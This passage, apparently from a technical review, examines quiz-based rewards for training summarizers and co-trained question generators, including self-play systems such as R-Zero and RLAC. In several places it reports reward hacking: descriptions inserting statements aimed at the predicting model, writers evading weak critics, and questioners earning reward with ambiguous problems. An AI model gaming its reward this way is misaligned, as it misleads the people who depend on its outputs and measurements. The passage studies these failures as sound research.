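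Combining several generators can cancel out some of their individual tendencies. Suppose a second generator asks about the lorry warning with probability 0.4, the crack with probability 0.3, and the repair deadline, the name and the date with probability 0.1 each. If each quiz question is equally likely to come from either generator, the average probabilities are 0.25 for the warning, 0.2 for the crack, 0.1 for the deadline, and 0.225 each for the name and the date. The best summary for this quiz contains the warning and either the name or the date. It would score 0.5625 with readers, up from 0.125 under the first generator alone but still below the possible 0.75. The score improves only because the two generators tend to ask about different facts. If both favoured names and dates, mixing them would change little, and the overlap that Alharbi and colleagues found on the narrow task suggests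 that models will sometimes favour the same facts.

A developer can more easily control which parts of a document the questions cover. Chan and Chan divide the document into segments and require the same number of questions from each. Within a segment, though, the model still determines which details the questions cover, and it may produce a question about a date instead of the sentence about lorries beside it. This method also doesn't account for importance, so a developer who wants the questions to match readers' needs would have to weight the segments.

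Keeping the question-generation method secret might also make questions harder to anticipate, but one competition shows the limits of this approach. *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams had two hours to answer 500 unseen questions, a time limit meant to stop them from tuning their systems to the test. But DataMorgana wrote the questions, and the organizers had given teams early access to it, which most used for training and evaluation. *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) describes how one team built a 100-question practice test from DataMorgana's published categories, adding questions that compared two things or covered two aspects of a topic. Both kinds also appeared in the real test.

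This resembles the state school tests with new questions but familiar content. Practice did not guarantee success, since the team came tenth of the twelve in its session. No group of teams practised on other questions for comparison, so we can't tell how much the access helped. Hiding the settings would have made the practice tests less accurate. It would do much less against a summarizer trained on the generator's quizzes, because that summarizer learns from its rewards alone. Secrecy makes more sense for a separate generator that the developer uses only for testing.

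A system can become familiar with even a varied mixture of questions. In *LTRR*, Kim and Diaz (2026) used DataMorgana questions of five types to train a system that chooses one of six search methods, or no search, for each question. On new questions from the same mixture, one version had an average answer score of 0.590, compared with 0.578 for the best single search method. The gain was small but statistically significant. They also trained versions without one of the question types and tested them on that type. With the same training method, scores rose from 0.581 to 0.602 on complex questions and from 0.578 to 0.593 on open-ended ones, barely changed on comparisons, and fell slightly on questions covering several aspects.

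So the system learned something useful from a stable mixture, and some of it carried over to unfamiliar types. The parallel with summarization is loose, because this system gets each question before it has to choose and a summarizer doesn't. For the summarizer, a mixture with fixed proportions is just another question distribution. Changing the proportions during training would make the distribution harder to fit at any given moment, but the summarizer can learn the changes if they follow a pattern, or fit the average if they average out over time.

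## How trained summarizers fare on questions from another source

Varying the questions makes them harder to target, but showing whether readers benefit requires a test on questions from another source. Each study below includes part of such a test.

### A test that separates memorization from targeting

Suppose a developer trains a summarizer on questions from generator A. Other questions come from generator B, a different model with different instructions, and from a group of readers who write questions about the documents without seeing any summary. The developer then runs five tests on the trained summarizer.

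| Questions | Documents | What a smaller gain than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A's training questions | Training documents | (starting point) |
| Fresh questions from A | Training documents | Memorized questions |
| Fresh questions from A | New documents | Memorized documents |
| Questions from B | The same new documents | Targeting of A's habits |
| Readers' questions | The same new documents | Targeting of habits that A and B share |

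An untrained version of the summarizer takes every test too, with the same budget and the same examinee. The gain from training on a set of questions Q is

$$\Delta_Q = R_Q(\text{trained}) - R_Q(\text{untrained})$$

Raw scores would mislead because they also depend on how hard each set of questions is. If a summarizer scores 0.80 on A's questions and 0.60 on B's after training, and scored 0.60 and 0.40 before, training added 0.20 on both sets and B's questions are simply harder. If it scored 0.60 and 0.58 before, training added 0.20 on A's questions but only 0.02 on B's, and targeting becomes a plausible explanation. An equal gain on both sets doesn't rule out targeting, since B may tend to generate the same kinds of questions as A. Only a test on readers' questions can rule it out.

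The gain on readers' questions can also be negative. In the bridge example, an untrained summarizer that picks two of the five facts at random scores 0.4 on anyone's questions. After training on the skewed generator, it keeps the inspector's name and the inspection date. This raises its score on the generator's questions by 0.30 but lowers its score on readers' questions by 0.275, so readers would have been better off without the training.

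The examinee also limits how much training can improve scores on each set of questions. If it already answers 95% of B's questions correctly from the untrained summarizer's summaries, training can raise that score by at most five percentage points. If it can't do arithmetic, no summary will help it with questions that need a calculation. The developer should therefore also test the examinee with the full document and with no summary, to measure how much room for improvement each set leaves.

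A stricter version trains a second summarizer on B and gives both summarizers both sets of questions. Writing S_A and S_B for their summaries,

$$C = \big[R_A(S_A)-R_A(S_B)\big] + \big[R_B(S_B)-R_B(S_A)\big]$$

Each bracket compares two summaries on the same questions, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't by itself make C positive. If both brackets are positive, each summarizer beats the other on the questions it was trained on. When the second generator is the one whose questions are mostly about the lorry warning and the crack, each bracket is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and C is 1.0.

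None of the four systems below has gone through the whole test, and none trains a question generator against the summarizer. With a co-trained generator, "A" would also have to include versions saved at several stages of training, because the final version may generate quite different questions from the first.

### Training on five questions per paper

Jeong and colleagues come closest, because they train a text summarizer on a quiz and test it on new documents. In their main experiment, the summarizer reads a scientific paper in chunks of about 500 tokens. After each chunk it rewrites a running summary of at most 500 tokens, and it can't go back to earlier chunks. The examinee uses the final summary to answer five multiple-choice questions. Another model wrote these in advance from the full paper, with instructions to write questions that require combining several sections.

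The examinee may also abstain by choosing "insufficient information". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a third of a point, and abstaining earns nothing, so random guessing among the four real options averages zero. The scores below are averages multiplied by 100.

Training used 533 papers. A full run of 1,000 steps, with eight papers per step, goes through each paper about fifteen times with the same five questions. The summarizer makes eight attempts each time, and this much repetition makes memorization possible. The test used 338 other papers.

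| Method | Standard questions | Questions on early sections |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.30 | 17.35 |
| Imitation of a stronger model's summaries | 38.76 | 12.47 |
| Quiz reward alone | 54.44 | 32.23 |
| Full method (MaxIM) | 66.39 | 48.55 |

The full method adds two rewards after every chunk. One measures how much the summary helps a second model predict the examinee's answers. The other measures how strongly the new summary depends on the previous summary and the latest chunk, which discourages the summarizer from making things up. Both fade out about halfway through training, leaving the quiz reward.

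On the standard questions, the full method more than doubles the untrained score. It even slightly beats the 64.32 that the untrained summarizer scores with a budget of 2,000 tokens. Since the test papers were new, the summarizer must have learned something that carries over between documents. But the same model wrote the training and test questions from the same instructions, so the summarizer could have learned to write better summaries, to anticipate the kinds of questions that model writes, or both.

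There is one sign of fitting to particular questions, but it comes from choosing among saved versions of the summarizer. Jeong and colleagues tested four variants of the method, which differed in when the extra rewards faded. For each variant, they saved a version every 25 steps and chose among them using 220 questions on 44 validation papers. The chosen versions scored between 73 and 76 on the validation papers but only 57 to 66 on the test papers. Choosing the best of up to 40 versions on so few questions inflates the chosen version's validation score. The validation papers may also have been easier.

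### Why the early-section questions do not settle the matter

The early-section questions cover only chunks 3 to 7 of a paper and concern technical details that appear nowhere else. They seem to be the change of questions that the test requires. Training with the full method still added 31.2 points on them, compared with 35.1 on the standard questions, so the benefit may seem to have carried over.

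However, the early-section test came with its own set of 525 training papers, and Jeong and colleagues adjusted one of the extra rewards separately for it, so the summarizers in the right-hand column were apparently trained on early-section questions. If so, the two columns show only that summarizers improve on the kind of question they were trained on, not what happens when the kind changes. Running each test on the other test's summarizers would give the crossed comparison described above.

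The lower scores in the right column don't show targeting either. The untrained summarizer also drops by 14 points between the columns, so most of the full method's 18-point drop needs another explanation. The questions in the right column may be harder. Position probably matters too, because a detail from an early chunk has to survive 13 to 22 more rewrites, any of which can permanently delete it.

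The imitation model learned to copy summaries written by a stronger model that could see the questions. Unlike the other trained models, it gained 7.5 points on the standard questions but lost 4.9 on the early-section ones. The description of the early-section test mentions no separate papers for imitation, so this model may have learned only from summaries written for the standard questions. If so, its results match the pattern that targeting would produce. But by the end of a paper, a quarter of the claims in its summaries lacked support in the source, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate over 25 rewrites. Such errors would damage early details most, so they could also explain the loss on early-section questions.

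### More answers from the examinee, and more facts in the summary

These scores depend on the examinee being allowed to abstain. When Jeong and colleagues removed that option, the examinee answered 87.7% to 94.0% of the questions correctly with every method and every budget. Once a summary had identified the paper's topic, the examinee could use its own knowledge to rule out implausible answers. A developer who used this version of the quiz would see hardly any effect of training or sign of targeting.

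When the examinee could abstain again, it did so on 68% of questions with the untrained summaries and on 32% with the full method's. It was nearly always right when it answered, so the difference in score comes almost entirely from how often it answered. Answering every question would have earned about 84 points, even at 87.7% accuracy. A summary could therefore score considerably higher by appearing to contain enough evidence, without containing any more facts.

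The summaries did change in substance, however. GPT-4.1, a model from a different company, checked each claim in the final summaries against the paper and found an average of 54.0 supported claims with the full method and 33.0 without training. The untrained summarizer's summaries covered half of the claims in each of the first five chunks but only 15% of those in the last five, where the full method's summaries covered 27%. Learning to make room for new material should help with almost any reader's questions.

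However, at a fixed length, choosing facts well matters at least as much as including more of them. One variant was trained on the two extra rewards without the final quiz reward. Its summaries contained the most supported claims, 63.4 on average, but scored only 50.30 on the quiz. GPT-4.1 judged them more useful than the untrained summarizer's in only 47.0% of comparisons.

These usefulness ratings can't substitute for readers' opinions, because GPT-4.1 had the papers' quiz questions when it rated the summaries. The ratings are also inconsistent. Summaries from MemAgent, a rival training method that scored 52.90 on the quiz, beat the untrained summaries 80.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the full method's summaries. But in direct comparisons at the same point in the paper, GPT-4.1 chose the full method's summaries over MemAgent's 54.8% of the time.

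### Equal scores in training, different results in use

In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained a model to keep notes on a simulated user during a conversation. The notes covered the user's goals, preferences and mood in at most 1,024 tokens. A chat assistant saw only the notes, the previous exchange and the newest message. Another model rated the accuracy of the final notes from 1 to 10 against the simulated user's true state, and this rating was the reward. GPT-4.1 then rated user satisfaction in 500 new conversations, without access to the notes.

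| Method | Accuracy of final notes | Change in satisfaction compared with no notes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.32 | −0.09 |
| Accuracy reward alone | 8.79 | −0.30 |
| MemAgent | 8.98 | −0.28 |
| Full method | 9.00 | +0.05 |

All three trained methods improved on the measure they trained for, and they ended within about 0.2 points of each other. But the assistant did worse with notes from two of them than with no notes, and these losses are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008 and 0.02). The full method's gain of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

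Jeong and colleagues attribute the losses to timing. The reward depended only on the last version of the notes, but the assistant used every version, so a wrong guess early in the conversation could mislead the assistant without lowering the reward. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the untrained model's final notes, 11% of claims contradicted the source, a higher share than with either harmful method, yet its notes did less damage.

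The mismatch lies mainly in when the assistant uses the notes, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about question generators. But it does show that a summarizer can improve on new examples of its training measure while becoming less useful for the notes' intended purpose. Judging by the first column alone, a developer would have had almost no reason to prefer the full method to MemAgent.

### When the question is always the same

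Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to summarize members of LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The model condenses about 5,000 tokens of profile text, professional records and job-search activity into a description of about 150 tokens. A larger model reads only the description and predicts whether the member will apply for a particular job. This set of questions is very narrow. Only the job varies, so no generator writes the questions.

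One version of the reward gave 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another also took confidence into account. For a job the member had applied for, it was

$$R = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

and for any other job it was the same quantity with the sign reversed. With this second reward, Arora and colleagues observed a "selection effect": the descriptions concentrated on the member's recent activity and included little from the other sources. A few decisive facts raise the predictor's confidence a great deal, while a subtler fact moves it only slightly and so earns almost nothing.

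The descriptions also began to include statements aimed at the predictor. One example, based on an invented member, ends by stating that the relevance score for certain kinds of job is extremely high, which supplies the predictor's answer but gives a human reader very little information about the person. In other runs, the model added a ranked list of jobs the member might like, and Arora and colleagues penalized extra paragraphs to prevent this.

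Their measurements support the second problem better than the first. A judging model rated how many of the input sources each description reflected, giving 80.1% with the confidence reward and 80.7% with the simple one. This measure could miss a real loss of content, since even a brief mention may count, but in that case the evidence for the loss is the researchers' own reading of the descriptions. Accuracy ratings fell more clearly, from 89.5% to 84.7%, and conciseness ratings fell from 94% to 75%.

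Arora and colleagues also tried the descriptions in LinkedIn's existing model for predicting engagement with jobs. They measured how often it ranks a job that drew a response above one that didn't, where guessing would give 0.5. Descriptions from an untrained summarizer scored 0.743, the same as the hand-built features they replaced. Training the summarizer on lists of jobs to be ranked raised the score to 0.749, and training it on single jobs raised it to 0.769. Arora and colleagues suggest that single-job training helped more because the existing model also judges one job at a time.

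That would be half of the crossed comparison, with each summarizer doing best on the task most like its training. The other half would test both summarizers on ranking lists. Without that test, it remains possible that the single-job summarizer is simply better at everything. The descriptions did help with a somewhat different task, rewriting search queries for job alerts. They raised click rates by a little over 1% in a replay of past activity, but a recruiter or career adviser would ask about much more than the next click.

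### More varied practice questions

If narrow questions encourage a narrow summary, more varied ones should help with questions from elsewhere. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, tested this on a system that compresses documents into numbers instead of text. A "cartridge" is a small block of trained values that a language model loads in place of a long document. Training it takes four steps, which they call self-study:

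1. A program picks a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document, along with a seed prompt, which is a short instruction for starting a conversation.
2. One copy of the language model reads both and writes a question or a request.
3. A second copy answers it with the passage in view.
4. Training adjusts the cartridge so that the model, using the cartridge instead of the passage, gives nearly the same probabilities for each next token of the conversation.

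The five types of seed prompt are structuring, summarization, question, use cases and creative. None refers to the document's subject, so the same prompts work for a financial report and a grammar book.

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges trained with all five types against cartridges trained with a single general prompt, which asks for a question or request about the text. They tested both on questions from existing benchmarks. On a benchmark that asks for translations from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook about it, the more varied prompts raised a score for overlap with the correct translation from 24.1 to 32.0. On questions about medical records, they raised accuracy by about five percentage points (from 43.6% to 48.4% in one account of the experiment and from 45.8% to 51.3% in another). On questions about scientific papers, they made no difference.

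The same model answered the same questions with both kinds of cartridge, so question difficulty can't explain the improvement. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that scores on the scientific questions didn't improve because most of those questions are factual and need little reasoning. If a general prompt mostly produces factual questions, as many generators do, training on them would already prepare a cartridge well for a factual test, and variety would matter only for the other two tests.

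Cartridges trained only to predict the document's own text could recite it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question. A cartridge that can reproduce a text must contain its facts, so the model evidently had the information but could not use it. An examinee can therefore fail on a new kind of question even when it has the relevant facts. A written summary is less prone to this problem because the examinee can read it like any other text, but a summary full of abbreviations or disconnected phrases could cause something similar.

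Each cartridge is trained on one collection of documents and used only for that collection, so comparing cartridges with summarizers can't show whether behavior learned from thousands of documents carries over to a new one.

### New questions on new documents

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, tested ComprExIT, a compressor that does have to handle new documents. Without access to the question, it turns a text into a quarter as many vectors as it has tokens (vectors are lists of numbers that a language model can read in place of tokens). The researchers trained it on six question-answering datasets, then tested it on held-out questions from those six and on six new datasets.

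They also tested the same language model with the full text, after light training of its own. The table gives average F1 scores for a model with three billion parameters. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. ICAE is an earlier compressor.

| What the model reads | Six familiar datasets | Six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 73.35 | 67.68 |
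| ComprExIT's vectors | 72.88 | 60.24 |
| ICAE's vectors | 65.92 | 51.93 |

The full-text row helps to separate the examinee's difficulties from the compressor's. Even with the full text, the examinee scores 5.7 points lower on the unfamiliar datasets, so their questions are harder for this model. With ComprExIT its score falls by 12.6 points, so the gap between compressed and full text grows from about 0.5 points to 7.4. A model with one billion parameters shows a similar change. ICAE's gap grows by about 8 points.

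A compressor that had fitted its training questions would be expected to show this pattern. Alternatively, the unfamiliar questions may depend more on small details, which any compressor would tend to lose. Comparison with an untrained compressor on the same budget could help distinguish these explanations, but these systems produce nothing usable before training. This comparison is possible with summarizers, because an ordinary language model can write a reasonable summary without any quiz-based training.

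Despite the near tie on the familiar datasets, ComprExIT falls 12.7 points short of the full text on one of them, SQuAD, and beats it by 6.0 on another, SearchQA. Compression can't add information, so where the compressed version scores higher, training must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the useful parts easier for the model to find or by teaching it the form of answer that the dataset expects. Some of that advantage may not carry over to other datasets. If so, the tie makes the compressor look better at preserving information than it is, and part of the drop on unfamiliar datasets comes from losing that advantage.

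The documents changed along with the questions. The unfamiliar datasets include biomedical texts, school textbooks and film plots, which a compressor may handle less well whatever the questions. Separating the effects of the two changes would require one test that changes only the kind of question and another that changes only the documents.

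## Whether a generator trained against the summarizer stays unpredictable

In all of these tests, the source of the questions stayed the same while the system trained, but a co-trained generator changes during training too. The generator's usual reward for a question is 1 − a(S, q), the reverse of the summarizer's.

In the bridge example, a generator that favoured names and dates taught the summarizer to keep the inspector's name and the inspection date. A co-trained generator would get a reward of 0 for asking about those two facts and 1 for asking about any of the other three. Training would move its questions to the lorry warning, the crack and the repair deadline, and the summarizer would have to start keeping those facts. The best reason to co-train a generator is that it breaks the summarizer's habit of keeping names and dates, which fresh questions from an unchanging generator would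 only reinforce.

But the incentive remains after the summary improves. Once the summary contains the warning and the crack, the generator is rewarded only for questions about the deadline, the name and the date. The reward doesn't take into account that readers ask about the warning eight times as often as about the date.

If the generator reads the summary before writing its questions, it can ask about a fact the summary omits. Every summary that is much shorter than its document omits something, so a capable generator could push every score close to zero, leaving GRPO with almost no differences in score to train on. If the generator sees only the document, training can at most teach it which kinds of facts the summarizer usually omits.

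### Two topics and room for one

Suppose the report contains only the lorry warning and the crack, the summary has room for one of them, and the generator has no access to the summary. If the summarizer always keeps the warning, the generator does best by asking about the crack. The summarizer then does best by keeping the crack instead, so the generator does best by asking about the warning, and the summarizer goes back to keeping the warning. The cycle never ends, because whichever items the two models choose, one of them would gain by switching.

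The questions in this cycle keep changing but remain predictable, because anyone who knows which topic the summarizer currently keeps can name the topic of the generator's next question.

Training changes behaviour in small steps rather than sudden switches, but small steps don't remove the cycle. Let p be the probability that the summary keeps the warning and q the probability that the quiz asks about it. The average quiz reward is

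$$R = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The summarizer raises R by increasing p whenever q is above one half, and the generator lowers R by decreasing q whenever p is above one half. If both take a step of size η at the same time, p changes by 2η(q − ½) and q changes by −2η(p − ½). Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from (½, ½) by 1 + 4η². So p and q circle that point and slowly drift away from it until they reach 0 or 1.

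A standard remedy is to have each model respond to the other's whole history instead of its latest version. In the two-topic example, the summarizer would keep the topic the generator had asked about most often, and the generator would ask about the topic the summarizer had kept least often. Game theorists call this fictitious play. If both start with the warning and stay with their current topic in a tie, the summarizer keeps the warning for 3 rounds, the crack for 10, and the warning again for 18. The runs get longer, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so each topic's share of the history approaches one half. Each share is within 0.10 of one half after 100 rounds and within 0.01 after 10,000.

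For large models, developers approximate this by saving old versions and drawing training opponents from them. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) note in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that such methods expose game-playing systems to a broader mixture of opponents and help reduce cycling. A summarizer trained against ten saved generators can't do well by fitting only the newest one.

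The average settles down, but the latest version may not. In round 100 of the example, the summarizer still keeps a single topic with certainty. A developer who released that version would give readers whichever topic happened to be in favour when training stopped. To get the benefit of the average, the developer would have to choose a saved summarizer at random for each document, or train one model to imitate the whole collection. (Whether an even split is what readers want is a question about equilibrium, not about cycling.)

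### Reacting to the generator and anticipating it

A summarizer that follows the generator around this cycle is reacting to it. To anticipate the generator, the summarizer would have to choose summaries partly for their effect on the generator's later questions. Training rewards this choice only if the summarizer's reward covers more than one version of the generator.

The two-topic game shows the difference. Write p′ and q′ for the probabilities in the next round, after the generator has updated, so that q′ = q − 2η(p − ½). If the summarizer's reward is the sum over both rounds, the effect of a small increase in p is

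$$2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - 4\eta\left(p'-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The left-hand term is the reaction to the current quiz, and the right-hand term comes from the generator's update. If the summarizer will favour the warning in the next round, favouring it now puts it at a disadvantage, because this drives the generator's questions towards the crack. The right-hand term therefore pulls p back towards one half and dampens the cycle.

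*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training rule with a term of this kind. Two learners using the rule settled on the even split in repeated matching pennies, which has the same structure as the two-topic game.

The ordinary quiz reward does not account for how a summary affects the generator's next update, because GRPO compares summaries under a single version of the generator, before that update happens. A summarizer trained this way has no incentive to hold back a topic now in order to draw the generator into a predictable question later. It would have that incentive if each reward included scores from several updates ahead, or if a developer did many complete training runs and kept the summarizer that finished best.

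### A quiz that changes by prompting

SummQ, in which Wang and colleagues set quiz writers against summary writers, uses only prompting and trains no weights. In each round, some agents write a summary and others write a quiz with ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer questions. Reviewing agents look for faults in both, an examinee takes the quiz, and the writers then revise. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains no complaints.

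Wang and colleagues divided each document into five equal parts and had GPT-4.1 match each question to one of them. In the first round, the questions clustered at the beginning and end, much like those in Chan and Chan's security study. By the third round they were more evenly spread, with more about the middle. A summarizer that had learned to favour the opening of a document would lose some of its advantage on the later quiz.

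The reason for the shift isn't clear. The quiz writers can see their previous quiz, and the quiz reviewers are supposed to check its coverage, so the questions might have spread out even if the summary had never changed. SummQ's quiz writers also receive no reward for making the examinee fail, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a trained opponent would do.

The main results are for MENSA, a collection of film scripts with human-written summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with those summaries, was 38.14 after one round, 40.55 after two and 41.58 after three. It then levelled off, at 41.62 after four and 41.53 after five. Without the quiz, the three-round score fell to 39.49. In a simpler version with one agent in each role, removing the quiz lowered the score more, from 39.30 to 34.30.

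The quiz clearly helped by this measure. The gain can't come only from fitting the 30 questions, because people who never saw the quiz wrote the reference summaries. But Wang and colleagues did not test a version that kept the same quiz for all three rounds. Removing the quiz also removed its reviewers and the examinee, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all this feedback rather than the effect of changing the questions. Length may also have contributed. Five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 research papers and preferred SummQ's to GPT-4o's 88% of the time, but only 65% after SummQ's summaries were shortened.

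*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) offers some theory on why repeated rounds of this kind stop helping. It analyses classifiers that train on examples chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong. It proves that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that label errors make the results worse still. A more elaborate arrangement of rounds guarantees more progress but is much more complex to run.

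SummQ's plateau after three rounds is probably a coincidence, since SummQ involves no training and its agents may have run out of useful corrections. The theory also concerns models that could in principle get every example right, whereas a summary with a tight length limit can't cover every question. Still, the theory gives reason to doubt that new questions about the latest failures must keep producing improvement.

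### A critic trained to find faults

*RLAC* (2025) trains both a writer and a critic. The writer produces a biography or a computer program, and the critic reads it and names one likely error. An external validator checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

The idea is that a text meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If R(c) is 1 when the text meets requirement c and 0 otherwise, the goal is to make the minimum of R(c) over all requirements equal to 1. Checking every requirement may be impractical, so the critic searches for the one the text is most likely to fail. A co-trained question generator that reads the summary would do nearly the same thing, except that it would look for missing facts instead of wrong ones.

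The biography experiments used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The main measure was FactScore, the share of a text's factual claims that Wikipedia supports. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with eight billion parameters, FactScore rose from 0.653 to 0.889 with 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 0.867 but needed 439,000 checks. On a set of programming benchmarks, one model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran far more tests.

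The paper claims that an adapting critic prevents reward hacking, meaning the writer can't raise its reward without real improvement. The most direct evidence is a comparison with an untrained critic. The table shows average counts for eight-sentence biographies written by a smaller model.

| Training of the writer | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
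| Against an untrained critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Against a trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

With the untrained critic, the writer reached a slightly higher FactScore, partly by stating fewer facts. It also learned to avoid whatever that critic tended to notice. Before long, only about 19% of the facts the critic flagged were wrong. Picking facts at random might have worked almost as well, since about 17.5% of the facts in the test biographies were wrong. With the trained critic, about 40% of the flagged facts were still wrong by the sixteenth round, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

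The code experiments show something similar. Over three rounds, the share of the untrained critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The writers ended at 92.1% and 93.3% on one benchmark, which looks like HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. If so, their final scores differ by two problems.

These results support the narrower claim that a writer finds it harder to evade a critic that keeps training, but they don't show that hacking is impossible. In the biography task, FactScore supplied both the validator's verdicts and the final test score, so a better score could mean either that the writer had become more accurate or that it had learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes. The reward also gives the writer no reason to include facts. The validator rejects a criticism unless the disputed fact appears in the sentence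 the critic names, so the critic can't successfully object to an omission. The writer facing the trained critic still kept its facts in this experiment.

That last gap matters most for a summarizer, whose main fault is omission. A co-trained generator would fill it by asking about missing facts, but it would need a validator that could tell an important omission from a trivial one. When *RLAC* replaced its validator's verdicts with random ones, the writer's FactScore fell to 0.607, below where it started. In a quiz, the generator usually writes the reference answers itself, so it can earn its reward with wrong answers if no one checks them.

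### What happens to question generators in self-play

The most detailed evidence on co-trained question generators comes from systems that train models to solve mathematics problems and contain no summarizers. In R-Zero, which several later studies examine, two copies of the same base model take turns training. A questioner writes mathematics problems, and a solver attempts each one several times. The questioner's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, which is meant to identify problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on problems with moderate agreement and treats the most common answer as correct.

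A problem with two natural readings can also split the solver's answers in half, which gives the questioner the highest possible reward even though the problem isn't difficult.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that R-Zero drifts towards such problems. They sampled 200 questions per round and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether each was valid, meaning it had no missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was 49.0% in the tenth. Filtering for middling agreement favoured the faulty questions, so only about 28% of those that passed the filter in round five were valid.

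To test whether faulty questions did harm, they trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those questions in the other. The model averaged 46.54 on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on the faulty set and 49.91 after training on the repaired one.

The questions also became more alike. The five most common types of problem made up 17% of the sample in the first round and 69% by the fifth. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it measures it by shared wording. It split the most common type of problem into 22 groups, so each group was small and received only a small penalty.

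*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identified the same weakness and another one. R-Zero compares questions only within the current batch, so its questioner can return to old questions in a later round without penalty. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to repeat an earlier one in substance rose from 71% to 84%. This resembles the cycling in the two-topic game, where the opponent's response causes the return, but R-Zero's questioner might return to old problems just because they still earn a reward.

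According to Dineen and colleagues, the decline starts almost at once. Between the first and second rounds, the questions became too easy, and average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a four-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an eight-billion-parameter model. Measures of repeated wording hardly changed during the whole run, so a developer watching only those would have missed the decline.

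A summarizer could easily target a questioner like this, because a few types of question would dominate even though each question would be new, the questions would look varied, and the generator would still be in training. So co-training alone doesn't keep a generator unpredictable. It is uncertain how far a summary quiz would decline in the same way, because R-Zero's questioner has no document to work from and gets its highest reward for disagreement, not for failure.

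### The remedies and their costs

*R-Diverse* stores a numerical representation of every usable question and penalizes the questioner for new ones that are too close to any single old question, or to the old questions on average. To keep differences in wording from hiding repeats, a code-writing model first turns each problem into a short program that solves it, and the system compares the programs. Under this method, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53% instead of rising. After five rounds, a four-billion-parameter solver averaged 52.59 on the mathematics benchmarks, while R-Zero peaked at about 49.1 and fell to 42.9.

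The advantage may be smaller than this suggests. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran both methods themselves on the same base model, R-Diverse's best score was 49.82 and R-Zero's was 49.10. R-Diverse also needs two extra models, and it mixes old questions into each round to keep the solver from forgetting earlier skills. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit subjects that are hard to express as programs, and inspection reports are hard to express that way.

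A memory would cause another problem for summaries. Weight limits matter in almost every bridge report, so a good generator should ask about them almost every time. A memory that covered all documents would treat these questions as repeats and steer the generator towards less useful ones. A developer could keep a separate memory for each document, but the generator could then develop the same patterns across documents as before.

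Li, Huang and colleagues instead check the questions themselves. They first train the solver to reject invalid questions, on examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. During self-play, the questioner loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses reject its question. A frozen copy of the base model then compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the question earns nothing if any of them is the same type of problem. If a share p of the batch is of that type, the question passes with probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 0.1 and 6% when p is 0.3.

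With both checks, 94.5% to 97.5% of the questions were valid in rounds four through ten. The solver's average in round ten was 51.92. R-Zero's was 34.60, by then well below the untrained model's 46.17. Both checks mattered, but removing the validity check did more damage in later rounds.

The drawbacks include needing a stronger model for labelling at the start and losing good questions. In a separate test in round ten, the solver correctly rejected 86.36% of invalid questions, and its average accuracy over valid and invalid questions was 72.93%, so it must have accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. Using a majority of several responses may reduce these mistakes, but a check that rejects so many sound questions could also change what the quiz covers. Stricter control of repetition, which compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, made the questions more varied but the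 solver worse. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that this stricter control may have blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

For a summary quiz, the repetition check has the same drawback as the memory. In the bridge example, half of readers' questions are about weight limits. If half the questions in a batch were also about weight limits, each of those would have only a 0.4% chance of passing.

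Dineen and colleagues use a method that needs no extra models. For each batch, they block a random part of the questioner's vocabulary so that it can't settle into a fixed set of phrases. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter solver from 39.4 to 43.8. With the four-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the score slightly, from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. The method also hurt performance when the questioner was larger than the solver.

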